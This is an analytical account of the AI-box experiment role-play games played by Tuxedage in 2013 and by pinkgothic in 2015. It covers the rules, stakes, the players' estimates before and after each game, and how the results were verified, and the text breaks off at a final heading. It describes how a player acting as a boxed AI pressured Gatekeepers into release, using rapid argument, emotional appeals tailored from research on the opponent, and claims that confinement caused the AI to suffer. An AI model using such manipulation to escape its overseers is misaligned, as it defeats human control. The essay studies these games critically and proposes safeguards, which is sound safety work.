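Yudkowsky had stopped playing the game by October 2008. In 2013 a LessWrong member called Tuxedage began playing the AI and disclosed much more than Yudkowsky had. He described his preparations, published an opponent's expectations and let a third person read a log. Between January and September he played three games against opponents who also used screen names. He lost to MixedNuts and later beat SoundLogic, playing the AI both times. He played the Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider.

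### January: MixedNuts refuses

MixedNuts, who also went by LeoTal, was the Gatekeeper in January 2013. The game probably used the standard rules, because Tuxedage wrote his own only after playing MixedNuts and Fjoelsvider. SoundLogic later wondered how MixedNuts had withstood six hours of play. That figure is second-hand, since SoundLogic had not taken part, but if it is roughly right, MixedNuts stayed about four hours past the usual minimum. Like McFadzean in 2002, he would then have risked losing when he could have left with a win.

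MixedNuts commented that he had approached the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, which "turned out to be the wrong perspective entirely". Tuxedage had exploited a vulnerability that MixedNuts knew well but had not prepared for, because he had never expected it to matter. He called the experience "emotionally wrecking", thought it had probably been worse for Tuxedage, and did not expect to play Gatekeeper again soon.

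MixedNuts had prepared for the wrong thing but still kept the AI in the box. That fits Shulman's theory fairly well, since bragging rights are a motive outside the game. But MixedNuts did not say he held out so that he could boast, and he may just have been stubborn.

The defeat left Tuxedage in what he called "incredibly frustrating weird mental states", and he said he would never play again. He concluded that the AI's task was "ridiculously easy", much easier than most people assumed, although a loss would normally suggest the opposite. One reader thought he had come close enough to show that a superhuman AI would have won. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell how close a Gatekeeper came to giving way, because the result is the same if the Gatekeeper was never tempted. Tuxedage accepted that he should not keep claiming the task was easy without a win to support it.

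### September: Tuxedage as Gatekeeper

Tuxedage played again seven months later, at first in the easier role of Gatekeeper. Fjoelsvider, a regular on LessWrong's chat channel, believed that an AI could easily escape from a box and wanted to test this by playing the AI. Tuxedage agreed to play against him and did not prepare.

They used the standard rules, with a two-hour minimum. About halfway through, Tuxedage wondered whether he could persuade the AI to stay in the box instead of just waiting for the time to run out. He mentioned the idea in the chat, and someone whose name he has removed told him to do it. Fjoelsvider conceded after an hour and 20 minutes and 7,066 words.

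The concession made the game a hold, which is slight evidence against Fjoelsvider's belief that escape is easy, though it was a single attempt. The result doesn't show how well Tuxedage would have resisted for the remaining 40 minutes, because his opponent stopped trying to get out.

Tuxedage announced this result together with the next one, in a post with "won—twice" in its title. He won once as Gatekeeper and once as the AI party, so the September games produced one hold and one release, though a reader could easily take the title to mean two releases. The two roles are too unequal for a combined count to mean much. In the same post, Tuxedage told Gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception was a statistical anomaly. On that view, his victory over Fjoelsvider needs little explanation.

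The AI party was released in one of the three games, and Tuxedage won one of his two games as the AI. The overall record he later claimed, three wins and three losses, also needs to be read with the roles in mind.

### The Tuxedage rules

For the game against SoundLogic, Tuxedage used his own rules, which required engagement and banned distractions. He thought distractions broke "immersion", the player's absorption in the story. He may have allowed himself a distraction in the previous game, if the person who encouraged him was a spectator.

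Both changes help the AI party. The duty to engage removes the Gatekeeper's easiest way to win. Tuxedage wrote that it also helped him carry out his plan to present arguments so quickly that his opponent would have little time to examine them. He pointed out that the AI had no matching duty to reply to the Gatekeeper. One reader would have understood the rule to mean only that the Gatekeeper may not deliberately ignore the AI. A Gatekeeper who took it that way could have thought for five minutes before each answer, which would have made speed much less useful to the AI.

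The ban on doing other things works more simply, since someone who is half reading Facebook is harder to draw into a story.

Tuxedage did not change the Gatekeeper's other defences, and even recommended one of them, which was to drop out of character. The AI party kept its power to decide most of the facts in the story.

Someone asked both players whether Tuxedage would have won under Yudkowsky's rules. In the comments under Tuxedage's post, SoundLogic described the rule changes as patches for a few holes and doubted that they had made a difference. Tuxedage thought he would have won this game anyway, but would have had a very slightly lower chance against other people. He admitted that he had designed his rules to be "marginally more advantageous to the AI".

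SoundLogic was a special case because he was so curious that he would have found it hard to ignore the AI even if the rules had let him. Another commenter replied that people without curiosity seem unlikely to play this game, let alone pay for it. If so, letting the Gatekeeper ignore the AI matters little among volunteers but could matter a good deal for a bored employee on a night shift. The players' verdict is also hard to reconcile with Tuxedage's remark that the duty to respond had helped his strategy. He may have overrated the rule when explaining his win, or underrated it when a reader asked whether he had needed it.

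### SoundLogic lets the AI out

SoundLogic paid a flat fee of $20 for the game and staked another $40 as Gatekeeper. Letting the AI out therefore cost him $60, instead of the $20 he would have paid if he had refused. There was no handicap, so Tuxedage would have paid nothing if he had lost.

Tuxedage wrote that the offer of money had overcome his reluctance to play, but he gave all of it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He did this so that nobody would suspect him of secretly returning SoundLogic's $40. The donation does address that suspicion, but it could also have weakened the stake if SoundLogic knew beforehand where the money would go and was happy for the institute to have it. SoundLogic said afterwards that the game had been "quite worth $40".

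When Tuxedage asked SoundLogic why he wanted to play, he said he could not imagine what kind of arguments might move him. He saw this as a glaring hole in his knowledge and was curious how he would respond. His attitude was close to the one Yudkowsky had looked for in his opponents, and to Shulman's curiosity.

Tuxedage insisted that SoundLogic had wanted to win. SoundLogic had the stake to lose, and he had won every game he had previously played as Gatekeeper (these games show how easily a Gatekeeper's win can go uncounted). He had at least learned how to refuse, though he may not have learned it against strong opponents. Alexei, who had read widely about the game and played Tuxedage later that month, told him that the other AI parties he knew of had played very poorly or had not tried very hard.

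SoundLogic's decision to let the AI out does not fit Shulman's theory well, because his money and his unbeaten record both gave him reasons outside the story to refuse. A defender of the theory could answer that $40 is not much and that his curiosity outweighed it.

Tuxedage prepared specifically for SoundLogic by finding out what he could about his opponent's ethics, opinions on AI and way of reasoning, partly from other people. After a few hours of planning, he had a script of 30 to 40 possible arguments, emotional appeals and forms of pressure. He estimated how long each would take and expected to have time for seven or eight at most. He also chose approaches he thought would reinforce one another.

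Tuxedage was so nervous during the game that his palms sweated and he had trouble typing. About halfway through, he abandoned an approach that was working and improvised another, which broke the immersion he had built up. SoundLogic told him afterwards that he had been close to giving in and that more pressure at that point might have been enough. Tuxedage recovered and won. He never used the approach he had saved for last, partly because even thinking about it made him uncomfortable.

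When Tuxedage described it to SoundLogic after the game, SoundLogic thought it would have worked if Tuxedage had carried it out properly, and that it would have left him seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time. Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure SoundLogic was all right and discussing the game with him as he had spent playing it.

Some readers found this hard to believe. One, who considered himself emotionally normal, could not see how words in a chat window, in an invented situation, could distress anybody so much. Another replied that a book had once made him truly depressed, so he could imagine a way of doing it, but not in two hours to someone who was on his guard. MixedNuts had been on his guard too, but he had expected something different.

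### Could a boxed AI have prepared like this?

Tuxedage said only that the percentage of his arguments he had tailored to SoundLogic was "High". He would neither confirm nor deny that he had found out who SoundLogic was. He said that SoundLogic had been a stranger when they arranged the game, and that he refused to play friends for fear of losing their friendship.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this kind of research belongs in the game. One complained that it violates the spirit of the experiment, since a boxed AI would know only what its keeper revealed about himself over the terminal. Another replied that the AI and its keeper might have discussed many subjects before the AI tried to escape, much as Tuxedage could chat with a future opponent. The critic answered that he meant research using outside sources, such as learning an opponent's identity and reading his Facebook page.

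The critic seems right about outside sources. A carefully boxed AI could learn a keeper's ethics by talking to him, but it could not ask his acquaintances. Tuxedage relied on a lot of second-hand information, and to that extent he had an advantage the AI would lack.

Another reader defended the planning as a good analogue of a real AI's superior intelligence. That is a reasonable defence of the hours Tuxedage spent on his script, because a faster mind might do the same work between two messages. But it doesn't justify collecting information beforehand, since thinking faster would not tell the AI what a keeper's friends know about him.

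Another commenter doubted that a superintelligence would need such information. He expected that differences between individuals would hardly affect the best techniques it could use on a trained and competent keeper. Tuxedage took nearly the opposite view of human players. He did not believe there was an easy, universal way to control people, and thought the AI party had to find the difficult one that suited a particular opponent. If he was right, his win over SoundLogic is weak evidence that he could have persuaded somebody he knew nothing about.

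### SoundLogic's estimates

Tuxedage questioned SoundLogic, the Gatekeeper, before and after the game, so there is a record of how confident he was and how far the game changed his mind. Finney had asked for similar questioning in 2002, but by third parties. Two of Tuxedage's questions concern an "Oracle AGI", an AI with general intelligence that only answers questions.

| SoundLogic's estimate of the chance that | Before | After |
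|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage would win this game | 1%, raised to 10% | (he won) |
| An Oracle AGI would win against SoundLogic | 30% | 99–100% |
| An Oracle AGI would win against the average person | 70% | 99–100% |
| Tuxedage would win against the average person | not given | 90% |
| Someone would create an AGI this century | 40% | 60% |

SoundLogic based the 1% on what he knew of Tuxedage himself, and raised it to 10% after hearing anecdotes about earlier games. His release of the AI does not prove him wrong, because he had allowed that he might lose and gave an Oracle AGI a 30% chance. Russell had also allowed that he might lose, if Arepo's summary is right.

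Before the game he evidently thought himself much harder to persuade than most people, since he gave the same machine a 70% chance against the average person. Afterwards he gave it the same chance against himself as against the average person. Part of this change is reasonable, because if a nervous human who had made a mistake halfway through could persuade him, a far more intelligent opponent very probably could too.

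There is much less evidence for the estimate of 90% for Tuxedage against the average person. Tuxedage had won one of his two games as the AI party, and he had tailored his play to the man he beat. The average person might also be less vulnerable than a LessWrong member. One commenter argued that an AI party could present a selection of frightening possibilities that all favoured release, and that a typical LessWrong reader would multiply each by its probability, add up the results and open the box. Someone without that habit would ignore the calculation. One reply was that other people have their own weaknesses and might accept, for instance, that it is unchristian to imprison a being that has done nothing wrong.

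The strangest change is the 20-point jump in the last line of the table. SoundLogic explained that the game had taught him how humans work and given him a better idea of how Yudkowsky thinks, and that he now considered Yudkowsky more likely to succeed. But he had played Tuxedage, not Yudkowsky, and losing to Tuxedage is hardly evidence about when anyone will build an AGI. The jump suggests that the game had impressed him more than it should have. That is a reason to discount his other answers too, particularly since Tuxedage, who had just beaten him, was asking the questions.

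### SoundLogic changes his mind

When a reader asked whether he still endorsed the release, SoundLogic replied that he was not completely sure and was more interested in how he would feel in a week or so. When asked again whether he stood by his decision, he said that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He rejected the suggestion that it had been a momentary lapse, because it had "lasted quite a while". He proposed that Tuxedage had put him through a phase in which he wanted to let the AI out.

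The result stands because, under a rules clarification that players have used, a Gatekeeper may not retract a release. Outsiders can infer from SoundLogic's later view that the case for release either did not hold up when he considered it calmly or had never depended much on reasons.

That is little comfort to anyone who plans to confine a real AI, since a superintelligence might need its keeper's agreement only once. But it does suggest imposing a compulsory delay before the keeper can release the AI. A commenter under Tuxedage's post proposed this, along with scheduled breaks and having other people read the transcript, including a hidden second keeper who also had to agree. Tuxedage had relied on denying SoundLogic time to think, so a delay would have taken away part of his method. The delay would have had to be long, though, if the phase lasted as long as SoundLogic says it did.

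Somebody objected that a better mind than Tuxedage's could keep up the feeling of a rapid attack despite the breaks, and claimed to have this effect on people sometimes by accident, even when days passed between conversations. The game can't settle the point, because SoundLogic had no such breaks.

### What MixedNuts could verify

Tuxedage expected accusations of fraud. He pointed to the donation, noted that the players had been strangers, and wrote that regulars on the chat channel could testify to how they had set up the game. SoundLogic also gave his own account of losing. Tuxedage then went further than Yudkowsky had by giving the log to MixedNuts, his Gatekeeper from January, whom he called "a sorta independent authority".

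According to Tuxedage, MixedNuts confirmed the outcome and found that he had violated neither the rules nor the spirit of the experiment. The commenter who confirmed it says only that they have read the logs of the game and that the logs follow the rules. That would be an odd comment to make about a log that ended in a refusal, so the difference probably doesn't matter much.

This is useful evidence against fabrication. It also makes crude cheating less likely, since MixedNuts would presumably have noticed if Tuxedage had offered SoundLogic money or threatened to hurt him. One reader suspected a subtler tactic, a kind of real-world blackmail. In his example, the AI party tells the Gatekeeper that advanced AI is coming, and that his actual children will suffer unless he resolves to release any AI, including the fictional one. MixedNuts's check is weaker evidence against this tactic, because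 a fair-minded judge might have allowed a prediction about the real future, which is neither a bribe nor a threat by the other player.

MixedNuts was only partly independent. Tuxedage chose him, and MixedNuts's own win against Tuxedage in January looked more impressive once Tuxedage beat SoundLogic. That is a weak motive for lying. A more serious problem is that the log contains only what the players typed there. If they had staged the conversation or made a private arrangement elsewhere, MixedNuts could have read the whole log, reported on it honestly, and still been deceived. His reading does make fraud harder, because the players would have had to write a convincing game or involve him in the deception.

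The log reader also could not replicate the result, since any number of readers would be confirming the same release by the same Gatekeeper. Tuxedage said he played further games because a single victory might be luck. He verified one of them the same way, with Alexei, another former opponent, reading the log. The Gatekeeper in that game wished to stay anonymous, which made a log reader more valuable because outsiders had no named Gatekeeper to question.

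Publishing the dialogue would have let everyone check what was said. One reader offered to add $100 to the prize for Tuxedage's next game if he won and released the full dialogue. Tuxedage replied that paying him to play another game would probably cost less than paying him to publish one. He shared Yudkowsky's worry that readers would dismiss the arguments.

A commenter answered this well. Even a reader too proud to admit that an argument could persuade him can admit that it could persuade someone else, and a varied collection of arguments that had each worked on someone would be a strong case against relying on a keeper. SoundLogic's privacy is perhaps a better reason to withhold this log, since Tuxedage aimed so much of what he wrote at SoundLogic's weaknesses.

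## Tuxedage's later games and the claimed record of three wins and three losses

After Tuxedage beat SoundLogic, more people challenged him than he wanted to play. He played two of them to find out whether he had won through skill or luck, and he lost to both. He then won two more games but published very little about them, and by the end of 2013 he was claiming a record of three wins and three losses.

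Tuxedage chose his opponents by charging a fee. On LessWrong, people who wanted to be Gatekeepers far outnumbered those willing to play the AI, and one would-be Gatekeeper could offer only about $5. Tuxedage first asked for $150 whatever the result and another $150 if he won. When the offers kept coming, he raised these fees to $300 and $450, and two people were still willing to pay.

These terms probably brought him harder opponents than taking the first volunteer would have. A Gatekeeper who gave himself a 2% chance of letting the AI out would expect the $450 to cost him $9 on average, while one who gave himself a 50% chance would expect it to cost $225. The game therefore looked cheapest to the people who were most confident they would refuse. They could still be wrong about themselves, but both men who paid also prepared for the game.

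### Alexei

Alexei had volunteered in the comments under Tuxedage's previous post. He called the releases "weak sauce" and wrote that saying no was not that hard. He asked for an opponent who had played the AI at least once, because he was fairly sure he would win and did not want to waste his time. Tuxedage answered that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI. Alexei replied that he had thought there were more, and that he was now less outraged but still disturbed that there were even that many.

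Tuxedage hesitated because he knew Alexei slightly and had a policy of not playing friends. He gave in because of the money and because he expected an interesting game.

The write-up gives the stakes as $300 to play and $750 if Tuxedage won. Going by his published terms, the $750 almost certainly includes the $300 fee, so a win added $450 and the total was not $1,050. Alexei's original offer supports this reading because it also added $450 for a win, with $150 going to Tuxedage and $300 to a charity, on top of a $150 fee.

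The winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which Alexei already gave money. He pointed out to Tuxedage that a payment might only replace a donation he would have made anyway, so he might be risking very little. This would be a serious problem if he had let the AI out, but it only makes the money less likely to be the reason he refused.

Before the game, Alexei worried that the AI could win easily by announcing that it had a mathematical algorithm that compelled the Gatekeeper to release it. He thought the rules would then require him to obey, but a Gatekeeper can accept any fact in the story and still refuse. His other worry, about the backstory, was more reasonable. He thought he might feel compelled to let the AI out if the AI party described a project that had taken impossibly high levels of care over safety.

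The two players tried several remedies. In one, the AI was a computer that the Gatekeeper had found in the desert, so no competent organisation could have made it safe. The additions grew into what Tuxedage called "a monstrous web of rules", and he agreed to replace them with a single change, which let the Gatekeeper rather than the AI party decide the facts of the imagined world. For instance, the Gatekeeper could declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day he kept it in, he could answer that nobody dies in this world, so he would not let it out.

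The change removed many of the arguments an AI could use. An offer to end disease, for example, would not tempt a Gatekeeper who had just abolished death. A real keeper could not abolish death by saying so, which makes Alexei's win weak evidence of how a real keeper would behave. The rest of the Tuxedage rules still applied, so Alexei had to engage with what the AI said. He later wrote that he came close to losing "a couple of times", even with the extra power.

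Tuxedage called it a mistake to have agreed to the change, but refused to use it as an excuse because he had thought it would lower his chances only slightly. He also reported that Alexei was now convinced that he himself would have lost under the original rules.

The conversation lasted exactly two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei had an engagement and left as soon as the allotted time was over. Tuxedage suspected that he would have won if he could have kept Alexei talking, and decided that future Gatekeepers should have at least four hours free. McFadzean had let Yudkowsky out after the allotted time in their game.

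Tuxedage thought his worst mistake was misreading his opponent, Alexei. He had expected an easy victory because he knew that Alexei was a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by their effect on total welfare), felt strongly about AI safety, and had little ability to compartmentalize his beliefs. In his earlier post, Tuxedage had warned Gatekeepers never to play a friend, because a friend can tailor the arguments better. He now decided that knowing each other had hindered both players, since Alexei also knew how he worked. Tuxedage lost despite putting more effort into this game than into any before it, which suggests that background knowledge about a Gatekeeper can mislead the AI party as well as help it.

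### The first anonymous Gatekeeper

The second bidder asked Tuxedage to leave out his name. He played for the same money under the Tuxedage rules, apparently without Alexei's amendment. He kept the AI in the box for the whole game, which lasted five hours and ran to about 17,000 words.

The Gatekeeper wanted to confirm that the game was trivial to win for anyone who did not take the conversation very seriously, and to understand why others had lost. He planned to steer the talk towards subjects that he knew would not move him. Tuxedage had given Gatekeepers much the same advice a few weeks earlier, when he told them to direct the argument and give half-hearted replies to difficult questions. The Gatekeeper had also read how heavily Tuxedage relied on scripts, and used deception to draw Tuxedage into the wrong ones.

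Tuxedage had expected a Gatekeeper to be passive and to care more about the experience than about winning. He was slow to notice the deception, though his accounts differ on whether he noticed it halfway through or only near the end. Together the players wrote about 57 words a minute, compared with about 87 in Alexei's game. The slower pace would have helped the Gatekeeper, because Tuxedage's method depended on giving his opponent no time to think.

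Once he understood what was happening, Tuxedage used the overtime rule. He made statements he thought would keep his opponent from leaving, and the Gatekeeper stayed. He had blamed his loss to Alexei on the lack of extra time, but here he probably had a couple of extra hours and still lost. He attributed this loss to the earlier disruption, which had broken the Gatekeeper's immersion and weakened everything he tried afterwards.

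The Gatekeeper won, but his account suggests that the game was close. He wrote that his plan worked for a long time, until Tuxedage did something that forced him to take a personal interest in the discussion. It was not a real-life threat and broke no rule. From then on he had to think about the arguments, and he saw what Tuxedage was doing only just before it was too late. He believed there was "a large chance" that he would have given in if Tuxedage had published less about his methods.

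This bears on a dispute among the readers of Tuxedage's previous post. One had argued that if people are ever going to guard a real AI, players should publish their logs so that future guards can learn to recognise the methods. Another doubted that reading a few logs would protect anyone, and recommended several years of therapy and many hours of meditation. The anonymous Gatekeeper had read only general descriptions of the method, not a log, and he thought they had probably saved him. He may have been mistaken about the reason, and an AI far more intelligent than Tuxedage might not repeat a method that its guards had read about. Still, his testimony is a reason to think that secrecy about these games makes Gatekeepers easier to persuade.

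Alexei read the log and confirmed in a comment that the game was real and that both players had followed the rules and the spirit of the experiment. Few people would suspect Tuxedage of inventing a defeat, so the check matters mainly for whether the Gatekeeper followed the rules. Alexei could tell from the log whether the Gatekeeper had engaged with the AI, but not whether he had another window open.

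### What the players had predicted

Tuxedage again asked his opponents for estimates before and after each game, and this time he also published his own.

| Estimate of the chance that | Alexei's game | First anonymous Gatekeeper's game |
|---|---|---|
| Tuxedage would win, according to Tuxedage | 90% | 85% |
| Tuxedage would win, according to the Gatekeeper | 2% | under 1% |
| An Oracle AGI would win against this Gatekeeper | 99% before, 99.9% or more after | 50% before, over 80% after |
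| An Oracle AGI would win against the average person | not given | 80% before, over 99% after |
| Tuxedage would win against the average person | 80% after | 90% after |
| Someone would create an AGI this century | 80% before and after | 5–10% before and after |

The Gatekeepers predicted the results much better than Tuxedage did. If his estimates had been right, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both games. By the Gatekeepers' estimates, the chance that they would both win was about 97%. Tuxedage gave his 90% estimate before he agreed to change the rules for the game against Alexei, but by his own account the change should have made little difference. He admitted that beating SoundLogic had made him overconfident. Shulman had said the same of Yudkowsky, who also followed a win with two losses.

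That does not make 2% and 1% good estimates. If Tuxedage had had a 40% chance of winning each game, he would still have lost both 36% of the time. SoundLogic had given him a 10% chance, so the three Gatekeepers' estimates together implied about one release in every eight series of three games, and the first series had one. The sample is small, but it suggests that they were overconfident too, as Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper concluded about themselves.

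Alexei had believed he could not lose because he could not imagine an argument that would persuade him. He came to consider this "a terrible method" of judging how easily somebody could persuade him. He gave up the reasoning that Yudkowsky had designed the game to challenge, even though he did not let the AI out. For this reason, one reader told Tuxedage that the two games were not complete losses.

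Tuxedage's games did less than Yudkowsky's to weaken the case for confining an AI. Alexei did not advocate confinement, since he already thought an Oracle AGI was 99% likely to beat him, and the anonymous Gatekeeper had given himself an even chance against one. Tuxedage wrote that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played people who believed they could lose to an AGI, so he was not sure he had changed anything.

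Unlike SoundLogic, neither man revised his estimate of the chance of an AGI this century. They seem to have been less carried away than he was, which is some reason to take their other answers seriously.

### Skill or luck

At the end of his write-up, Tuxedage offered two explanations of his results and let readers choose between them. He might be good at the game and have lost the last two games because of handicaps and bad circumstances. Or he might have beaten SoundLogic by luck, and the later Gatekeepers might have praised him because they had paid him. He called this "post-purchase rationalization", the habit of persuading oneself that an expensive purchase was worth it.

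The suspicion about the praise is reasonable. Both men had paid $300 and said afterwards that it was worth the money, and someone who has paid that much to refuse a request would feel rather foolish if refusing had been easy. They were also answering questions from the man they had just beaten, and it is easy for a winner to be generous. But both admitted in public that they had been wrong about themselves, which people do not usually do to feel better about a purchase. The anonymous Gatekeeper also gave a fairly specific account of when the danger began and how he got out of it. Their reports of nearly losing are probably sincere, though neither man could know how close he had come.

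Tuxedage was responsible for most of the circumstances used to explain his losses, which weakens the explanation. He agreed to the new rule, chose an opponent he knew, and published the hints that his next opponent used. A player who loses can nearly always find something that went wrong, and Tuxedage also made a mistake in the game he won against SoundLogic.

However, luck alone does not explain that win very well, given SoundLogic's unbeaten record, and Alexei was convinced that Tuxedage had won it through skill. The results cannot distinguish a good player from a moderately good one. After the two losses, Tuxedage had won one of his four games as the AI. A player with a 25% chance in each game would get exactly that result 42% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would get it 25% of the time. Tuxedage later wrote that luck was usually a huge factor and that he had no method that guaranteed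 a win.

After looking at Yudkowsky's games and these, one reader concluded that the AI seemed to have no chance once a serious sum was at stake. He wondered whether SoundLogic had given up his $40 as a compliment to a good opponent. He overlooked Shulman, who released the AI despite such a stake. Tuxedage conceded that the reader might have a point, since he had lost to both of his recent opponents and both had been determined to win, but he doubted that wanting to win mattered so much. His own write-up supports the theory more than this reply does. In it, he named as one of his mistakes that he had gone into the anonymous game counting on an opponent who wanted to learn more than to win.

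Losing upset Tuxedage for days, as it had in January. He also disliked what the game was training him to do, and said some of the tactics he had invented were manipulative enough to disgust him, though the rules allowed them. He raised his price to $3,000 a game, plus another $3,000 if he won, and hoped nobody would pay it.

### DEA7TH and a second anonymous Gatekeeper

Tuxedage played again within weeks. In October 2013 he announced in an open thread, a LessWrong page for short items, that he had played the AI against a member called DEA7TH over Skype and had won. He said he would not write the game up because many people had convinced him that he had given away too much and had hurt his own chances and those of future AI parties.

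Tuxedage also posted the result as a reply to an earlier challenge, evidently from DEA7TH. The challenger had called his chance of losing to a very competent human "very low", and had promised to help the AI party by describing his own personality and taking an active part in the conversation. If he kept that promise, Tuxedage got from the Gatekeeper himself the kind of information he had gathered from other people before the SoundLogic game, which is closer to a boxed AI's position. However, a Gatekeeper who tries to help the AI party is hardly typical, and the AI's release in this game may be weak evidence of how a guarded Gatekeeper would act.

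It is unclear what rules the two men used, how long they played, or whether DEA7TH paid anything, although the $3,000 price was then only a few weeks old. Tuxedage announced the win under the challenge, where DEA7TH could easily have contradicted him. Apart from that, the only evidence for the release appears to be Tuxedage's word.

Even less is known about the last win. In a brief note with his account of the two September losses, Tuxedage reported that he had won "a second game" against a Gatekeeper who wished to remain anonymous, and that this made his record three wins and three losses. He probably meant his second win since the write-up. The words could also describe a rematch with the first anonymous Gatekeeper, which would be much more interesting because that man had already learned how Tuxedage played. The stake, rules and length are again unclear, and this time there seems to have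 been no log reader.

### Which three wins?

Tuxedage's totals are confusing because he sometimes counted his win as Gatekeeper. On 5 September 2013 he added a note to his account of the January loss, saying that he had since played two more games and won both. He had been the Gatekeeper in the first, against Fjoelsvider, and the second was against SoundLogic. On 30 December he added that he had "lost two more AI box experiments, and won two more", and gave the record as three wins and three losses.

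The December note does not make clear what "more" is counted from. If he was adding to the September note, he had four wins and three losses. If he was counting everything since January, he had two wins and three losses. Neither total matches the record beside it, but the list of games resolves the difficulty:

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Result | Tuxedage's record as the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
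| MixedNuts | AI party | Hold | 0 wins, 1 loss |
| Fjoelsvider | Gatekeeper | Hold | unchanged |
| SoundLogic | AI party | Release | 1 win, 1 loss |
| Alexei | AI party | Hold | 1 win, 2 losses |
| First anonymous Gatekeeper | AI party | Hold | 1 win, 3 losses |
| DEA7TH | AI party | Release | 2 wins, 3 losses |
| Second anonymous Gatekeeper | AI party | Release | 3 wins, 3 losses |

Tuxedage won four of his seven games, including three of the six in which he played the AI. The claimed record therefore covers only his games as the AI and leaves out the one against Fjoelsvider. Counting the Fjoelsvider game but overlooking the one with DEA7TH also gives three wins, but only two releases in five attempts. However, the DEA7TH game is one of the two extra wins in the December note, and including it would raise that count to four wins.

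If all the reports are true, Tuxedage was released in half of his games as the AI. The evidence for the three releases is very uneven. For one, SoundLogic described his own defeat and MixedNuts read the log, but the other two depend almost entirely on short announcements by Tuxedage. He had reported his defeats at length, which makes his claims of winning easier to believe. If we count only the games he wrote up in detail, he was released in one of four.

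## The 2015 win that pinkgothic described in public

The evidence for Tuxedage's last two wins is mostly his own word. In September 2015 a player called pinkgothic posted a much fuller account on LessWrong, *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describing a game pinkgothic had won as the AI party that spring. The post came with logs of the game, the players' discussions before and after it, and the private messages they exchanged while playing.

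The players had not planned to publish the logs, in which pinkgothic promises to keep them private. They agreed to do so only later, which the secrecy rule allows. In the post, pinkgothic gave the reason that people had hinted for years at some simple trick for winning, and that a full account of how the AI was released might help readers build up a defence against the argument, or at least notice that they had none.

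### Two role-players

The Gatekeeper appears in the logs as Tarwedge. He and pinkgothic had done text role-play together for several years, and they played this game without money. He wanted to win because he believed an AI could not get out if the Gatekeeper did his job, and to test whether he would hold to his position.

Novelty attracted pinkgothic to the game. In the post, pinkgothic reports being a poor debater who yields easily to other people and never expected to win. A second game, with pinkgothic as Gatekeeper against a different opponent, was planned but never took place.

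Pinkgothic's preparation was modest compared with Tuxedage's script of 30 to 40 approaches. The day before the game, pinkgothic drafted a rough order of arguments, nearly all of which could lead to the same final one. The draft included some personal information about Tarwedge for emergencies, but pinkgothic never used it and thought afterwards that it would have backfired. On the day, pinkgothic played from inside a closet with a lamp, pillows and a bottle of Coke, to shut out distractions and make it easier to act like something that wanted to get out.

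Tuxedage had warned Gatekeepers against playing a friend, partly because they would empathise more with the AI party. He also suspected that good authors, who can make readers sympathise with a character, would be much better than most people at playing the AI. Both points apply here, since Tarwedge faced a practised role-player whom he knew well, and pinkgothic deliberately drew on their trust in each other to make the AI seem trusting.

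A partner in role-playing might also let the AI out because it makes a better story. That was roughly the danger in 2002, when Yudkowsky asked Sandberg to label any role-playing version as such. By the post's own account, pinkgothic often prefers to see a character lose. If Tarwedge had the same taste, he might not have minded losing either, but what he said before the game points the other way. Like SoundLogic, he answered Tuxedage's standard questions before and after playing:

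| Tarwedge's estimate of the chance that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pinkgothic would win this game | 0% | (pinkgothic won) |
| An Oracle AI would win against Tarwedge | 25% | 90% |
| An Oracle AI would win against the average person | 80% | 100% |
| pinkgothic would win against the average person | not given | 75% |
| Someone would create a general AI this century | 30% | 50% |

A single release disproves an estimate of 0%, but not SoundLogic's estimate of 10%. Tarwedge justified his 0% by saying that he meant to keep the AI in by any means. He had treated an intention as a forecast, the mistake Yudkowsky designed the game to expose.

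Tarwedge already gave a real Oracle AI a one-in-four chance against him, though, so he was not the kind of Gatekeeper Yudkowsky had looked for. His last answer rose by 20 points, as SoundLogic's had, but losing a role-playing game is no better evidence about the future of AI research in his case than in SoundLogic's.

### The rules and the agreed scenario

The two used the Tuxedage rules and set the game at two and a half hours. Before starting, pinkgothic proposed some background, which Tarwedge accepted. Tarwedge would play the head of the project that had built the AI. He had not built it himself. His staff were competent, trusted his judgement completely, and had left him to decide whether the AI was a threat. Nobody knew how capable it was or whether it was Friendly. He also agreed that he had both the ability and the right to let it out.

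Settling this openly avoided a problem that arises when the AI party supplies the facts. In a later LessWrong thread, *ai box experiment are people still interested*, a reader pointed out that the AI is allowed to lie, so a Gatekeeper needs a way to tell the AI player's statements about the setting from the AI's claims. Tarwedge knew which facts he had accepted as a player, and anyone can now read those facts.

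The same reader saw a second flaw, which is that the Gatekeeper must stay engaged while the AI party may fall silent and bore him into giving up. That did not happen in this game. Pinkgothic tried to answer whatever Tarwedge asked, though the rules did not require it, and this let Tarwedge control the conversation for about two hours.

### How Tarwedge lost

Tarwedge did much of what Tuxedage recommends to Gatekeepers. He asked so many questions that the AI was too busy to make its case. He treated it as an early prototype, tried to trap it in an ethical contradiction, and declined to discuss his own ethics. He told pinkgothic afterwards that he had been trying to use up the time, and had briefly thought of persuading the AI to stay in the box, as Tuxedage did with Fjoelsvider.

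To ask his questions, the gatekeeper had to play his role seriously, and pinkgothic thought this made it harder for him to drop out of character later. Neither player saw this drawback at the time. For most of the game, pinkgothic had no chance to rush him as Tuxedage had rushed SoundLogic, so a release does not always depend on speed.

In the last 40 minutes or so, Tarwedge began to argue about whether the AI should go free. Within the story, his decision depended on how a keeper ought to treat a being that can suffer. The AI claimed that confinement was cruel to it and asked whether it could trust someone with so much power over it. As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, Tarwedge felt that he had run out of reasons to refuse, or could no longer recall them. He asked a few more questions and then let the AI out.

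Tarwedge still had an obvious reason to keep the AI in the box. He had accepted that nobody knew whether it was Friendly, so for all he knew, releasing it could be a catastrophe. Yet pinkgothic hardly mentions that danger in describing the session. In 2002 Finney had wondered what harm the Gatekeepers thought would follow if they let the AI out. Tarwedge seems to have imagined the AI's suffering far more vividly than any harm it might do, and a Gatekeeper trained to think about that harm might well have decided differently.

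A computer restart may have contributed to Tarwedge's loss. He had been keeping notes, but he lost them when Windows restarted to install an update about 37 minutes before the end, and he then could not find his arguments.

### Two minutes late

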